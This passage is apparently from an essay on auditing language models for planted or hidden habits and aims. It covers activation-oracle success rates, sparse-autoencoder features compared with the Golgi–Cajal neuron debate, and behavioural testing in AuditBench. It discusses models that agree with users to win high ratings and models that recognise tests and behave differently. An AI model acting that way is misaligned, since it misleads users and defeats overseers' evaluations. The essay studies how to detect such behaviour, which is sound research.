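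Success depended strongly on how the model acquired the habit. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right answer 41 percent of the time for models trained directly, but only 16 percent for models that learned the habit by imitating those models' answers. The figure was about 11 percent when the researchers worked the habit into a normal stage of training, which is probably more realistic. The best results also generally required comparison with an earlier version of the model, which an investigator may not have.

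Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion weights and harmless habits, so their figures may not carry over to large models. But their main point does not depend on the exact figures. If two models behave alike and a tool works on only one, the tool's success rate on planted habits is a poor guide to its success on natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

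Many of these "aims" are also closer to habits. A model that mentions submarines whenever a conversation turns to war need not have an aim in doing so. To show that it has one, an investigator would have to find that it changes its behaviour to reach the same result. For example, a model that agrees with its users might be following a rule of agreeing or aiming for high ratings. The two explanations make the same predictions unless disagreeing would get a higher rating. Finding a feature labelled "agreement" would not distinguish them, but testing the model with users who reward honest criticism might.

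### What Cajal could not do

Researchers can test artificial networks in ways that were impossible for anatomists. Cajal could not stain the same piece of brain 96 times from different starting points, or restore a living brain to its earlier state and change a single connection. Researchers also know a network's wiring completely, with no resolution limit like the one that hid the synaptic cleft. When two explanations disagree, a researcher can search for an input for which their predictions differ and run the network on it within seconds. These advantages give defenders of current tools good reason to be optimistic. Researchers found several of the failures described above because they could repeat their experiments and change one thing at a time.

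But Golgi and Cajal's dispute had a definite answer, because a membrane either separated two nerve cells or did not. A feature has no membrane, so if one SAE finds "blue" and "square" and another finds "blue square", there may be no finer detail that would show which features are the real units. Sceptics are right that a better SAE might not resolve this.

The contrast is less sharp for the neuron doctrine's claim that the neuron is the basic unit of function. Neuroscientists were still disputing that claim in 2005, long after they had agreed that membranes separate neurons. The search for a network's features is more like that dispute than like the argument about fused axons. The best unit may depend on what a researcher wants to explain, but a claim about what happens when someone removes or changes that unit can still be true or false.

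A model's aim may be even less like a cell, because it need not be stored in any one place. The claim that a model aims at high ratings is partly a prediction about what it would do in untried situations. Investigators can check many such predictions without looking inside the model, and in AuditBench this worked better than examining its internals. But behaviour alone may not be enough if a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it. An internal feature that reliably predicts and controls the behaviour would then be valuable evidence, even if another SAE would have split it into three features.
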